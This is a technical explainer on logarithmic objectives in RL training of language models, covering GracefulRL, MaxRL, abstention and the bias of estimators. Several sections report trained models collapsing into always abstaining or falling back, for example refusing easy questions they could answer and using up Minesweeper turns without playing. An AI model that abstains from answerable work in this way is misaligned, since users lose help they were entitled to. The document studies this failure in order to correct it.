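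Logarithmic barriers raise the same problem, with $f$ as the margin that remains before a limit. *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes an algorithm, LB-SGD, that recalculates the step size at every step so that no margin shrinks by more than half. It does this from estimates of each margin and of how fast the step would shrink it. In the example, the formula allows a step size of about $x^2/8$ near zero, so each step increases $x$ by about one eighth of its value. If the cautious estimate of a margin reaches zero, the only safe step size is zero and the algorithm stops. The convergence proof therefore has to show that training stays away from the limits.

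Ni and Kamgarpour (2023), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, apply LB-SGD to policies that must keep several average returns above zero during training. They prove that, with high probability, the returns stay above zero throughout. The proof requires a starting policy that is known to be safe and, near any limit, a direction that increases all the small margins at once. In their gridworld experiments, two other methods also stayed safe, but only with manually tuned step sizes.

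### Other terms and other prompts

A term near zero also affects the terms that share its parameters. Suppose the chat assistant averages 0.001 for helpfulness and 0.9 for harmlessness. A parameter change that raises helpfulness by 0.0001 (10 per cent) and lowers harmlessness by 0.05 (5.6 per cent) increases the sum of logarithms, although the absolute loss is 500 times the gain.

One term in a batch can outweigh all the others combined. Suppose 100 terms have gradients $\nabla f_i$ of equal length, and 99 of the terms equal 0.5 while one equals 0.001. Each gradient is weighted by $1/f_i$, so the 99 terms have weights of 2, which add up to 198, and the last has a weight of 1,000. The last term determines most of the update even if the other 99 gradients all point in the opposite direction. Scaling down the combined gradient does not change this, because it shrinks every contribution by the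 same factor.

The Adam optimiser limits the size of the jump but prolongs its effect. Suppose a parameter's gradient is usually about 1 but reaches 1,000 for a single step. With Adam's usual settings, the divisor it applies to that parameter's updates rises from 1 to about 32 and takes almost 6,000 steps to fall back to 2. For much of that time, the parameter responds weakly to ordinary gradients.

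### How the term depends on the parameters

These examples assume that $f$ is as easy to move near zero as anywhere else. Often it isn't. If a parameter $z$ produces $f$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d \log f}{dz} = \frac{1}{f}\,\frac{df}{dz},$$

and the slope stays moderate if $df/dz$ shrinks as fast as $f$ does.

| How $z$ produces $f$ | Slope of $f$ | Slope of $\log f$ | Slope of $\log f$ at $f = 0.001$ |
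|---|---|---|---|
| $f = z$ | 1 | $1/f$ | 1,000 |
| $f = z^2$ | $2\sqrt{f}$ | $2/\sqrt{f}$ | 63 |
| $f = \mathrm{sigmoid}(z)$ | $f(1-f)$ | $1-f$ | 0.999 |
| $f = e^z$ | $f$ | 1 | 1 |

If a term $f$ is the sigmoid of $z$, the slope of $\log f$ with respect to $z$ never exceeds 1. If $f = e^z$, then $\log f = z$, so the slope is always 1.

If we write $x = \mathrm{sigmoid}(z)$ in the overshooting example, the slope in $z$ is $1 - 2x$ and the curvature is at most 0.5 in magnitude. A step size of 1 is therefore safe everywhere. Eight steps of this size raise $x$ from 0.001 to above 0.4, and no step can leave the domain because a sigmoid is always between 0 and 1.

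An average return can behave in either way. If the rewards are never negative,

$$\frac{\nabla_\theta J}{J} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\,r\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\,]}{\mathbb{E}[\,r\,]}$$

is a weighted average of the log-probability gradients of the rollouts, so it cannot be longer than the longest of them, however small $J$ is. But $J$ can also be small because positive and negative rewards cancel. Suppose a policy earns +1 in 50.05 per cent of rollouts and −1 in the rest, and that $z$ controls the odds through a sigmoid. Then $J$ is 0.001, its slope in $z$ is about 0.5, and the slope of $\log J$ is about 500. The margins in Ni and Kamgarpour's problem can behave like this, because the quantities they constrain are averages of scores between −1 and 1.

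### Rare outcomes of a softmax policy

A language model chooses each token with a softmax. The network computes a number $z_a$, called a *logit*, for every option $a$, and the option's probability $\pi(a)$ is $e^{z_a}$ divided by the sum of these exponentials over all options. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) derives how the logits respond to training. The slope of $\log \pi(a)$ is $1 - \pi(a)$ with respect to $z_a$ and $-\pi(b)$ with respect to the logit of another option $b$, so it is always between −1 and 1. An ordinary policy gradient gives $z_a$ an expected update of $\pi(a)A(a)$, where $A(a)$ is the option's advantage. Even an excellent option therefore gets an expected update of only a thousandth of its advantage if its probability is 0.001.

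*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds the same factor for whole outcomes and attributes it to sampling, since a policy gradient can reinforce an outcome only as often as the policy produces it. The paper corrects for this by scaling by the inverse of the probability. The logarithm applies this scaling automatically because its derivative is $1/p$. If $p$ is a free parameter, the gradient grows without bound as $p$ approaches zero, but in a softmax policy the $1/p$ cancels the factor $p$ that makes the ordinary gradient vanish.

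### GracefulRL

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, use this cancellation to train models that can either attempt a task or take a safe fallback, such as answering "I don't know" or undoing their changes. Each rollout ends in success, fallback or error, with probabilities $p_S$, $p_F$ and $p_E$ and rewards of 1, $c$ and 0, where $c$ is between 0 and 1. Because $p_S + p_F = 1 - p_E$, the expected reward is

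$$p_S + c\,p_F = (1-c)\,p_S + c\,(1-p_E).$$

The right-hand side is a weighted sum of two terms, the probability of success and the probability of avoiding an error. The GracefulRL objective is the log-sum with the same terms and weights:

$$(1-c)\log p_S + c\log(1-p_E).$$

At $c = 0$ only success counts, and at $c = 1$ only the avoidance of errors.

Arora and colleagues interpret the logarithms as barriers. Both terms fall towards minus infinity as the probability of an error approaches one, and the first also does as the probability of success approaches zero. A policy that always falls back has an expected reward of $c$ but a log-sum of minus infinity.

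Their first proposition explains why training on the expected reward can get stuck. Write $g_o$ for the average log-probability gradient of the rollouts that end in outcome $o$. Then $\nabla p_o = p_o g_o$. The three probabilities always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to zero, and the gradient of the expected reward becomes

$$(1-c)\,p_S\,g_S - c\,p_E\,g_E.$$

If the logit gradients have length at most $B$ and a rollout has at most $H$ steps, each $g_o$ has length at most $G = 2HB$. The gradient then has length at most $G(p_S + p_E)$, which shrinks to zero as fallback becomes certain. The same argument works for the other two outcomes.

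For the log-sum, the gradient is

$$(1-c)\,g_S - c\,\frac{p_E}{1-p_E}\,g_E.$$

As fallback becomes certain, the second part vanishes but $(1-c)g_S$ remains. By the second proposition, the gradient stays bounded and does not vanish as the policy approaches certain fallback or certain error. For example, suppose a softmax over three logits gives success and error a probability of 0.001 each and fallback 0.998, with $c = 0.4$. The slope in the success logit is then 0.0006 for the expected reward and 0.6 for the log-sum.

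The second proposition also assumes that some direction in the network's parameter space still makes better outcomes more likely. This holds for the three-logit softmax, where the length of $g_S$ approaches $\sqrt{2}$, but a large network might violate it. When fallback is nearly certain, the surviving gradient is proportional to $1-c$, so it is weaker for more cautious settings. Both propositions concern exact gradients, but a finite group of rollouts may contain no successes.

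The logarithms also change which policy is best. Suppose the model succeeds at a given problem with fixed probability $q$ whenever it tries. The expected reward is highest if it always tries when $q > c$ and never tries when $q < c$. Under the GracefulRL objective, it should still always try when $q > c$, but when $q < c$ it should try in a fraction $(1-c)/(1-q)$ of rollouts. At $c = 0.8$ and $q = 0.1$, it would try 22 per cent of the time and make an error 20 per cent of the time. These attempts can reveal that the model has improved, but they lower the average reward to 0.64, compared with 0.8 for always falling back.

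### Independent evidence of the collapse

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action*, studied the same failure with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, $-\lambda$ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Adding $\lambda$ and dividing by $1 + \lambda$ turns this into the reward above, with $c = \lambda/(1+\lambda)$. They trained Qwen2.5 models on a mix of trivia questions hard enough that answering all of them loses points on average. The model's first token was either "answer" or "refuse", so they could read its probability of answering directly.

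The researchers tested the 1.5-billion-parameter model on 500 questions that it could usually answer. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94 to 97 per cent of the time. When the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, as a control, the median stayed at 1.000. The penalties on hard questions had evidently made the model stop answering easy ones too, through shared parameters. At the end of training, the reward gradient on a fixed set of questions had a length of zero, compared with 108 in the control.

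A policy can recover from a vanishing gradient. In one run, a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps and stayed near a probability of $10^{-4}$ for about 6,000 more steps before recovering.

Che and colleagues show that several standard safeguards fail for the same reason. The usual penalty for moving away from the original model is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the trained policy from it, which contains terms of the form $\pi \log \pi$. The slope of these terms in a logit vanishes with $\pi$, as does the slope of an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness. Reversing the divergence gives a term with $-\log \pi$ alone, which acts as a barrier and keeps the answer rate from falling to zero. Group normalisation doesn't solve the problem. It makes the expected push proportional to the square root of the answer rate, but only while the rate is well above $1/G$, where $G$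 is now the number of rollouts in a group. Below that, the push is again proportional to the rate itself.

### The algorithm and its smoothing constant

GracefulRL applies the log-sum by counting outcomes. If $N_S$ rollouts in a group succeed and $N_F$ fall back, it scores each rollout as follows and then subtracts the group's mean:

| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| Success | $\dfrac{1-c}{N_S+\epsilon} + \dfrac{c}{N_S+N_F+\epsilon}$ |
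| Fallback | $\dfrac{c}{N_S+N_F+\epsilon}$ |
| Error | 0 |

The method is a special case of TailRL, the algorithm from *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, with the smoothing constant $\epsilon$ added.

With 32 rollouts (1 success, 27 fallbacks and 4 errors) and $c = 0.4$, subtracting the mean from the plain rewards gives advantages of +0.63 for the success, +0.03 for each fallback and −0.37 for each error, so training makes fallback more common. With $\epsilon = 0$, GracefulRL gives +0.58, −0.02 and −0.03, so only the success has a positive advantage. If no rollout succeeds, the first fraction drops out and the update only favours fallbacks over errors.

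Setting $\epsilon = 1$ halves the first fraction when only one rollout succeeds, because the denominator rises from 1 to 2, but hardly changes it when 16 succeed. Smoothing therefore shrinks the large, erratic weights most. Arora and colleagues prove that for a fixed number of rollouts, smoothing shifts the expected update by an amount proportional to $\epsilon$ when $\epsilon$ is small, so the squared bias is proportional to $\epsilon^2$. If smoothing initially lowers the variance in proportion to $\epsilon$, the total squared error must fall for some small $\epsilon$.

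This argument barely applies to $\epsilon = 1$, the value used for language models, because 1 is not small compared with a count of 1. The support for that value comes from experiments. A 1.7-billion-parameter model reached a higher training reward with $\epsilon = 1$ than with $\epsilon = 0$ throughout the first 400 steps. In a maze task, larger values worked best early in training and $\epsilon = 1$ worked best later.

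### Results in mazes

Arora and colleagues designed that task, SafeMaze, as a small test of the theory. An agent on a 15 × 15 grid can solve a maze to reach a goal or follow a clear passage to a safe square. Hitting a wall or running out of time is an error. Every goal is reachable within the time limit, so a perfect agent would never need the safe square.

With a fallback reward of 0.4, GRPO and RLOO (a policy gradient method with a leave-one-out baseline) both learned within a few steps to go to the safe square every time. RLOO also collapsed at 0.3 and at every value tested above 0.4. At 0.1 it stopped using the safe square and made many errors, and at 0.2 it still succeeded sometimes but soon stopped improving. The initial success rate was close to 0.2, so falling back gave a higher average reward at first whenever the fallback reward was above that. The vanishing gradient explains why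 the policy did not return to the goal. Entropy bonuses did not prevent the collapse, as Che and colleagues' analysis predicts.

After 20,000 steps, GracefulRL achieved more successes with fewer errors than two stronger alternatives, one of which tied the fallback reward to the current success rate. The result held across three random seeds. But GracefulRL could still collapse. At $c = 0.8$, it ended up always falling back with 16 or 32 rollouts per update, and it kept some successes only with 64 rollouts.

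### Results in mathematics

Arora and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on mathematics. They ended each problem with an instruction on how cautious to be, which corresponded to a value of $c$ from 0 to 0.8. On problems from AIME, an American competition, changing the instruction from $c = 0$ to the most cautious one lowered the larger model's error rate from 79.1 to 8.9 per cent and its success rate by 3.1 percentage points. Its success rate at $c = 0$ was at most 20.9 per cent, so it lost at least one in seven of its correct answers. With the most cautious instruction, it left more than 70 per cent of the problems unanswered.

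With $c = 0.4$, the smaller model learned to abstain on every training problem when trained with RLOO. With GracefulRL, it reached 21 per cent success with 58 per cent abstention. Tying the fallback reward to the success rate caused the opposite failure, and both models eventually almost stopped abstaining.

GracefulRL also achieved more successes at a given error rate than RLCR, a method that trains a model to state its confidence and then discards low-confidence answers. That comparison may understate what confidence training can do. RLCR gives equal weight to correctness and to the accuracy of the stated confidence, and Che and colleagues calculate that this makes the incentive to answer correctly disappear as confidence approaches zero. The smaller RLCR model's stated confidences on the training problems were all 0, 0.1 or 0.2. For the larger model, Arora and colleagues used a checkpoint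 from step 800, although its accuracy on AIME had peaked around step 400.

Che and colleagues recommend a version that gives correctness more weight. The model answers every question during training, and the designer applies a confidence threshold only afterwards, so training cannot reinforce abstaining. With double weight on correctness, the share of questions their 1.5-billion-parameter model answered rose from 47 to about 80 per cent, and its accuracy rose from 43 to 69 per cent. They read the confidence from the network's internal state instead of asking the model to write it down. Neither group compared this version with GracefulRL.

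### Results in Minesweeper

A confidence score for a single answer is of little use when a model must make a series of irreversible moves. Arora and colleagues tested this case by training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to play Minesweeper on a 6 × 6 board with six mines. A game counts as a success if the model reveals every safe cell, an error if it hits a mine, and a fallback if it runs out of turns. They trained the model on 8-turn games and tested it on 500 new puzzles with 12 turns each. The comparison method at $c = 0$ was MaxRL, from *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, which uses only the logarithm of the success probability.

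| Training method | Error, % | Fallback, % | Success, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxRL ($c = 0$) | 17.0 | 15.6 | 67.4 |
| GracefulRL, $c = 0.25$ | 13.4 | 20.6 | 66.0 |
| GracefulRL, $c = 0.5$ | 6.0 | 16.6 | 77.4 |
| GracefulRL, $c = 0.75$ | 5.6 | 20.8 | 73.6 |
| RLOO, $c = 0.5$ | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |

At $c = 0.5$, GracefulRL had more successes and fewer errors than MaxRL. Arora and colleagues suggest that learning to avoid mines kept the model in positions where it could still win. MaxRL's errors were concentrated late in the game, when a risky guess might earn a reward but a safe move that left the puzzle unsolved would not. Chance variation among 500 puzzles would not explain the 10-point gain, but the result comes from one training run per setting, and success did not rise at $c = 0.25$. RLOO learned to use up its turns without solving anything, which is easy in this version because revealing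 an already visible cell uses a turn and carries no risk.

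## Estimating the inverse-value weight from samples

An algorithm that uses the inverse-value weight $1/J$ has to re-estimate the policy's average return $J$ at every training step. It can score a batch of $B$ rollouts, take the sample average $\hat J$ and use the plug-in estimate $1/\hat J$, as GracefulRL does with its outcome counts. Even when $\hat J$ is an unbiased estimate of $J$, $1/\hat J$ overestimates $1/J$ on average.

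### Why the plug-in estimate is biased

Suppose the chat assistant's true average for helpfulness is 0.1, and a small batch gives an estimate of either 0.05 or 0.15 with equal chance. The estimates average 0.1, but the corresponding weights are 20 and 6.7, which average 13.3 instead of 10. An underestimate raises the weight more than an equally large overestimate lowers it.

To find the size of the bias, write $\hat J = J + e$, where $e$ is the sampling error. A second-order expansion gives

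$$\frac{1}{\hat J} \approx \frac{1}{J} - \frac{e}{J^2} + \frac{e^2}{J^3}.$$

The error averages zero, so the middle term disappears on average. The average of $e^2$ is $\sigma^2/B$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the reward on one rollout. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{\hat J}\Big] \approx \frac{1}{J}\Big(1 + \frac{\sigma^2}{B J^2}\Big).$$

With a standard deviation of 0.1 and 64 rollouts, the weight is too large by about 0.06 per cent when $J$ is 0.5, by 1.6 per cent when it is 0.1, and by 39 per cent when it is 0.02. The last figure is rough, because the expansion requires errors small compared with $J$.

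For a 0/1 reward, the variance is $J(1-J)$ and the relative bias is about $(1-J)/(BJ)$. This bias is small only if a typical batch contains many successes. The exact average of $1/\hat J$ is infinite, because every rollout in the batch may fail. At a pass rate of 0.1, all the rollouts fail in about one of every 850 batches of 64.

The formula describes only the weight. If the same rollouts also supply the gradient estimate that the weight multiplies, the errors in the two are correlated, because a batch with unusually many successes has a larger gradient estimate and a smaller weight. These two effects generally do not cancel for graded rewards, but they do cancel at second order for 0/1 rewards, so in that case using the same batch for both is better than the formula suggests.

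### Amplified noise

Even if the weight were known exactly, it would multiply the noise in a term's gradient estimate as well as the gradient. Suppose the assistant averages 0.02 for helpfulness and 0.8 for harmlessness, and both scores have a standard deviation of 0.1. Dividing by the averages gives standard deviations of 5 and 0.125. Helpfulness then contributes 40 times as much noise to the combined advantage as harmlessness does, and reducing its noise to the same level would take 1,600 times as many rollouts.

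The noise is easier to accept if helpfulness can improve. If it cannot, for example because the assistant lacks a tool that the task requires and the few marks above zero are grader errors, the true gradient is zero. Multiplying the estimated gradient by 50 then only amplifies noise, which moves parameters that harmlessness also uses. A better estimate of $J$ would not help, because the weight is already correct.

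### How many samples the theory requires

Ganesh and Aggarwal analyse how the plug-in bias affects the number of rollouts that training needs. They consider any concave function of several average returns, with $\varepsilon$ as the permitted shortfall from the best achievable value. They cite a 2021 proof by Bai and colleagues that a policy gradient method can solve this problem with on the order of $\varepsilon^{-4}$ samples. Ordinary reinforcement learning with a single reward needs only $\varepsilon^{-2}$. Reducing the permitted shortfall tenfold therefore multiplies the samples by 10,000 for the concave problem, compared with 100 for a single reward.

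Ganesh and Aggarwal attribute the difference to the bias. If one assumes only that the slope of the objective does not change abruptly, the best general bound on the bias shrinks like $1/\sqrt{B}$, so keeping the bias below $\varepsilon$ takes about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ rollouts per iteration. This bias does not arise with a single reward, because the objective is then linear and its constant slope does not have to be estimated.

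Two methods reach $\varepsilon^{-2}$, apart from logarithmic factors. Both use the *natural policy gradient*, which rescales the gradient according to how strongly each parameter change alters the policy's action probabilities.

One way to reach a total of about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ rollouts is the plain plug-in method, which uses one batch to estimate the returns and fresh batches to estimate the gradient. This works when the curvature of the slope is also bounded. The bias then shrinks like $1/B$, as in the expansion above, so a batch of about $1/\varepsilon$ rollouts is enough, and the method needs about $1/\varepsilon$ iterations.

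The other way handles less smooth objectives with a *multi-level Monte Carlo* estimator, which has the bias of a large batch at a much lower average cost. At each iteration it works as follows:

1. Draw a random level $Q$, which equals 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8 and so on.
2. Sample $2^Q$ rollouts, unless that exceeds a limit $B_{\max}$, in which case sample one.
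3. Compute the slope, which for the logarithm is $1/\hat J$, from the first rollout alone.
4. If $2^Q$ was within the limit, compute the slope from all the rollouts and from the first half of them, multiply the difference by $2^Q$, and add it to the slope from the first rollout.

The factor $2^Q$ compensates for higher levels being sampled less often. On average, when the differences between estimates from successive batch sizes are added, the intermediate estimates cancel, leaving the estimate from a batch of $B_{\max}$. With $B_{\max} = 1{,}024$, the estimator has the same bias as an estimate from 1,024 rollouts but uses only about 10 rollouts on average.

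In exchange, the variance grows with the logarithm of $B_{\max}$, whereas the variance of an ordinary batch estimate shrinks as the batch grows. Individual estimates can also have the wrong sign. For example, if $Q = 1$ and the two rollouts return 0.2 and 1.0, the slope is 5 when calculated from the first rollout alone and 1.67 when calculated from both. The estimate is then $5 + 2(1.67 - 5) = -1.67$, so for that iteration the algorithm trains to lower the term instead of raising it.

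For the log-sum, the simpler method has the same guarantee, again provided every average return stays above some $\delta > 0$. A small $\delta$ makes the constants large. For $\delta = 0.01$, the bound on how fast the weight can change is $1/\delta^2$, or 10,000, and the bound on the next derivative is $2/\delta^3$, or 2 million. The estimates must also stay away from zero, because the algorithm computes the weight as $1/\hat J$. A policy with a pass rate of 0.3 satisfies the condition on $J$, but the first rollout in the multi-level estimator returns zero 70 per cent of the time, which leaves the weight undefined.

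The theorems bound the average shortfall over all iterations, and the bound includes an extra error term if the network cannot represent the best policy. The theorems also assume that every direction in parameter space changes the policy's behaviour, an assumption that large networks may violate.

### Averaging over the successes

When the term is a pass rate $p$, an algorithm need not compute $1/\hat p$ separately, because the gradient of $\log p$ is an average over successful rollouts. MaxRL, which *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* introduced in February 2026, estimates this average directly. It samples $N$ rollouts for a prompt, counts the successes $K$, and averages over those:

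$$\hat g = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{N} r_j\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_j \mid x).$$

If $K = 0$, it skips the prompt. Ordinary REINFORCE has the same sum but divides by $N$.

The bias of this estimate is easy to calculate. Whenever the group contains at least one success, the average over successes has the correct expected value, $\nabla_\theta p / p$. Otherwise the estimate is zero. The chance of at least one success is $1 - (1-p)^N$, so

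$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g] = \frac{1 - (1-p)^N}{p}\, \nabla_\theta p.$$

With 16 rollouts and a pass rate of 0.01, the weight is about 14.9, compared with 100 for the exact logarithm. It is lower because 85 per cent of groups of 16 rollouts contain no success and contribute nothing.

As $p$ approaches zero, the estimated weight approaches $N$, so the sample size caps the weight without a constant that the designer has to choose. This cap also prevents 16 rollouts from reproducing large differences between the exact weights of rarely solved prompts. The exact weight for a prompt with a pass rate of 0.001 is ten times that for a prompt with a pass rate of 0.01, but the estimated weights are 15.9 and 14.9.

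The estimate is biased for the logarithm, but it is unbiased for a different objective. The logarithm has the expansion

$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{(1-p)^k}{k},$$

in which $(1-p)^k$ is the probability that $k$ independent attempts all fail. Keeping only the first $N$ terms gives an objective whose gradient is exactly $\mathbb{E}[\hat g]$. With $N = 1$ it is expected reward, up to a constant, and as $N$ grows it approaches the logarithm. More rollouts make REINFORCE less noisy without changing what it maximises. In MaxRL they also change the objective, so two runs with different group sizes are not maximising quite the same thing.

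The published algorithm adds a baseline. In a group with at least one success, each rollout gets the advantage $(r_j - \bar r)/\bar r$, where $\bar r = K/N$. This is GRPO's formula with the mean in place of the standard deviation. If one of 16 rollouts succeeds, its advantage is +15 and each failure gets −1, compared with +3.87 and −0.26 under GRPO. The algorithm skips groups without a success. With the baseline, those groups would have pushed the policy away from its failures, so skipping them lowers the order of the approximation from $N$ to $N-1$, and the weight in the example from 14.9 to 14.0. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes the same advantage for prompts with some successes, under the name Linear-REINFORCE.

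The estimator extends to several pass rates at once, as in GracefulRL. Suppose a checker judges 16 of the assistant's responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and finds that 2 are helpful and 12 are harmless. The designer can then give each response a reward of 1/2 if it is helpful plus 1/12 if it is harmless. In expectation, the update follows the gradient of the sum of the logs of the two pass rates, again with each weight capped at 16.

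### Comparing the weights

For a single prompt, all these methods follow $\nabla_\theta p$ times a weight. The table gives the weight at several pass rates. "GRPO, ideal" divides by the true standard deviation, and the columns for 16 rollouts include the effect of sampling. The MaxRL column uses the version without a baseline.

| Pass rate | Expected reward | GRPO, ideal | GRPO, 16 rollouts | MaxRL, 16 rollouts | Exact logarithm |
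|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 31.6 | 3.9 | 15.9 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 10.1 | 3.7 | 14.9 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 8.1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 10.1 | 3.7 | 1.0 | 1.01 |

The finite-group values for GRPO follow from a formula in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) when the small constant in GRPO's denominator is negligible. As the pass rate falls to zero, GRPO's weight approaches $\sqrt{N-1}$, so sampling caps it too, at a much lower level than MaxRL's. With 16 rollouts, GRPO's extra weight on nearly mastered prompts is also smaller than in the ideal formula.

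Davis and Recht show that for 0/1 rewards, choosing the advantages amounts to choosing an objective. Many algorithms maximise the average over prompts of $h(p)$, where $p$ is the success probability on a prompt and $h$ is an increasing function. Ordinary REINFORCE uses $h(p) = p$, averaging over successes uses approximately $\log p$, and GRPO uses approximately $2\arcsin\sqrt p$. GRPO's function is finite at $p = 0$, so gains on other prompts can offset complete failure on one, which the logarithm does not allow. If GRPO divided by the variance instead of the standard deviation, $h$ would be approximately the log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$.

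The gradient of $\log p$ can be estimated without bias if the sample size can vary. Davis and Recht describe an algorithm that samples until it has a chosen number of correct responses and then averages over them. Its gradient is unbiased because it never skips a prompt. At a pass rate of 0.01, one correct response takes 100 rollouts on average, and at a pass rate of zero the algorithm never stops. With a fixed number of rollouts $N$, no rule that scales the successful rollouts by a function of $K$ gives an unbiased gradient of $\log p$. *RL2ML* proves that the weight from any such rule is a polynomial in $p$ of degree at most $N-1$, while $\log p$ requires the weight $1/p$, which is not a polynomial.

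### Reasons to doubt the logarithm

An unbiased estimate is useful only if the logarithm is the right target. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* calls it the principled choice because it is the standard objective in supervised learning. Davis and Recht disagree. They point out that $\sum \log p$ is a true likelihood only if each question has a single correct response, and they see no reason to prefer any $h$ to plain $p$. With one question, every increasing $h$ gives the same best policy. With many questions and a sufficiently flexible model, the best policy answers all of them correctly under any choice of $h$. They compare choosing $h$ to choosing between two standard losses for classifiers, where the better one depends on the task.

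This argument concerns the optimum, and Davis and Recht accept that $h$ may affect the path of training. A model with limited capacity or training time has to neglect something, and $h$ influences what it neglects. Whether the logarithm leads to a better choice is an empirical question.

*RL2ML* considers finite training in more detail, for weights of the form $p^{-\gamma}$. This is the α-fair family with prompts as the terms, and $\gamma = 1$ again gives the logarithm. For an update of fixed length, the best $\gamma$ depends on how the designer will evaluate the model and how easily training changes each prompt's pass rate. A hard prompt with a large weight may take up much of the update while hardly improving. The analysis gives a condition under which a $\gamma$ slightly below 1 would raise the evaluation score faster, but it assumes that the gradients of different prompts are orthogonal.

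Averaging over successes also affects the noise. In REINFORCE, a group with one success in 16 rollouts produces an update about one sixteenth as long as a group with 16 successes. In MaxRL without a baseline, the two updates have the same expected length, even though one is based on a single rollout and the other on 16. With $\gamma$ above 1, the group with one success would get the longer update.

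For a prompt with a pass rate of 0.01 and 16 rollouts, the ratio of noise to signal is nearly the same in MaxRL as in REINFORCE. Most groups that contain a success contain exactly one, so MaxRL multiplies almost all of that prompt's updates by the same factor of 16. The larger noise still matters because it is added to the updates from other prompts.

A higher cap makes this worse. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) trains models for the case where a user samples $N$ answers and needs only one to be correct. The weight for that objective, $N(1-p)^{N-1}$, also approaches $N$ for hard prompts, and the variance of its gradient estimate can grow like $N^2$. The paper substitutes a normalised weight that stops this growth but makes the gradients of hard prompts too small, and argues that updates that are too small are better than updates that are too large.

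### MaxRL's experiments

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* first tests the method, MaxRL, on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. An image classifier computes the probability of the correct label, so the paper can compare MaxRL, which used only whether sampled labels were correct, with training that maximised the logarithm of that probability exactly. REINFORCE made no meaningful progress from the low initial pass rates, even with very many samples per image. MaxRL improved steadily with more samples and came close to the results of exact training.

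In the next test, a transformer with about 3 million parameters trained for 9,000 steps on a million different mazes, never repeating one. The number of rollouts per maze ranged from 4 to 128. MaxRL with 4 rollouts outperformed RLOO with 128, and MaxRL with 16 outperformed GRPO with 128. Both results held for *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, at every $k$ tested. After training with RLOO or GRPO, extra attempts hardly helped, because the model kept solving the same mazes and failing the rest.

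One experiment trained a 360-million-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, for up to 50 passes over the data. RLOO and GRPO reached their best single-attempt accuracy after about 10 passes. MaxRL improved more slowly, but it overtook them at about 30 passes and was still improving at the end. MaxRL also kept pass@k above the untrained model's level for much of training, whereas RLOO and GRPO lowered it substantially.

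The largest runs trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems for 1,000 steps, with 16 rollouts per problem. On four benchmarks, MaxRL's single-attempt accuracy was similar to or better than GRPO's. Its pass@k was higher than both GRPO's and the untrained model's in seven of the eight model-benchmark combinations. MaxRL needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer attempts than GRPO to reach the same pass@k. This saving requires a perfect checker to pick out the correct attempt, which is available for formal proofs but not for essays.

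Consistent with the theory, the gains are largest where hard prompts have a low but non-zero pass rate. During training, MaxRL also found at least one correct answer for a larger share of the problems than GRPO did. But with 16 rollouts, the published algorithm's weight cannot exceed 15, so the Qwen3 results show the value of a moderate extra weight on hard problems but provide little evidence about the exact logarithm. *RL2ML* cautions that changing the weights also changes the size of the update, so a method may appear better in such comparisons only because it takes larger steps. Adam removes only part of this difference in step size.

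### Graded rewards

MaxRL requires a 0/1 reward. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, published in September 2026 by a team that includes some of the same researchers, extends it to graded rewards between 0 and 1. Any threshold $\tau$ turns a graded reward into a success or failure, according to whether the reward exceeds $\tau$. TailRL maximises the logarithm of the success probability, averaged over all thresholds:

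$$\int_0^1 \log \Pr\big(r(y) > \tau\big)\, d\tau.$$

TailRL's objective differs from both log objectives for graded rewards discussed so far. Suppose a policy earns a reward of 0.2 in half of its rollouts and 1 in the rest. The logarithm of the average reward is $\log 0.6 = -0.51$, and the average of the logarithms is −0.80. TailRL's objective is $0.8 \log 0.5 = -0.55$, because the reward always exceeds thresholds below 0.2 and exceeds those between 0.2 and 1 half of the time.

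TailRL's gradient, unlike the log-sum's, also depends on the reward's units. If a reward is multiplied by 10 and the range of thresholds is extended to match, the objective and its gradient grow tenfold. A designer who adds TailRL objectives for several reward terms must therefore choose the terms' scales, as in a plain sum. The objective is also minus infinity for a policy whose reward can never exceed 0.5, even if the policy always earns 0.5.

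In practice the last problem does not arise, because TailRL works with a finite group. At each threshold, it divides one unit of credit equally among the rollouts that exceed it. A rollout's score is its total credit over all thresholds, and thresholds that no rollout exceeds add nothing. For four rollouts with rewards of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the scores are:

| Reward | Credit up to 0.1 | Credit from 0.1 to 0.2 | Credit from 0.2 to 0.9 | Score |
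|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.025 | 0 | 0 | 0.025 |
| 0.1 | 0.025 | 0 | 0 | 0.025 |
| 0.2 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.075 |
| 0.9 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.7 | 0.775 |

The best rollout has 4.5 times the reward of the next best but more than 10 times the score. As in MaxRL, the expected update exactly matches that of an approximation whose order equals the number of rollouts. Subtracting the group's average score lowers the order by one. With 0/1 rewards, the method reduces to MaxRL.

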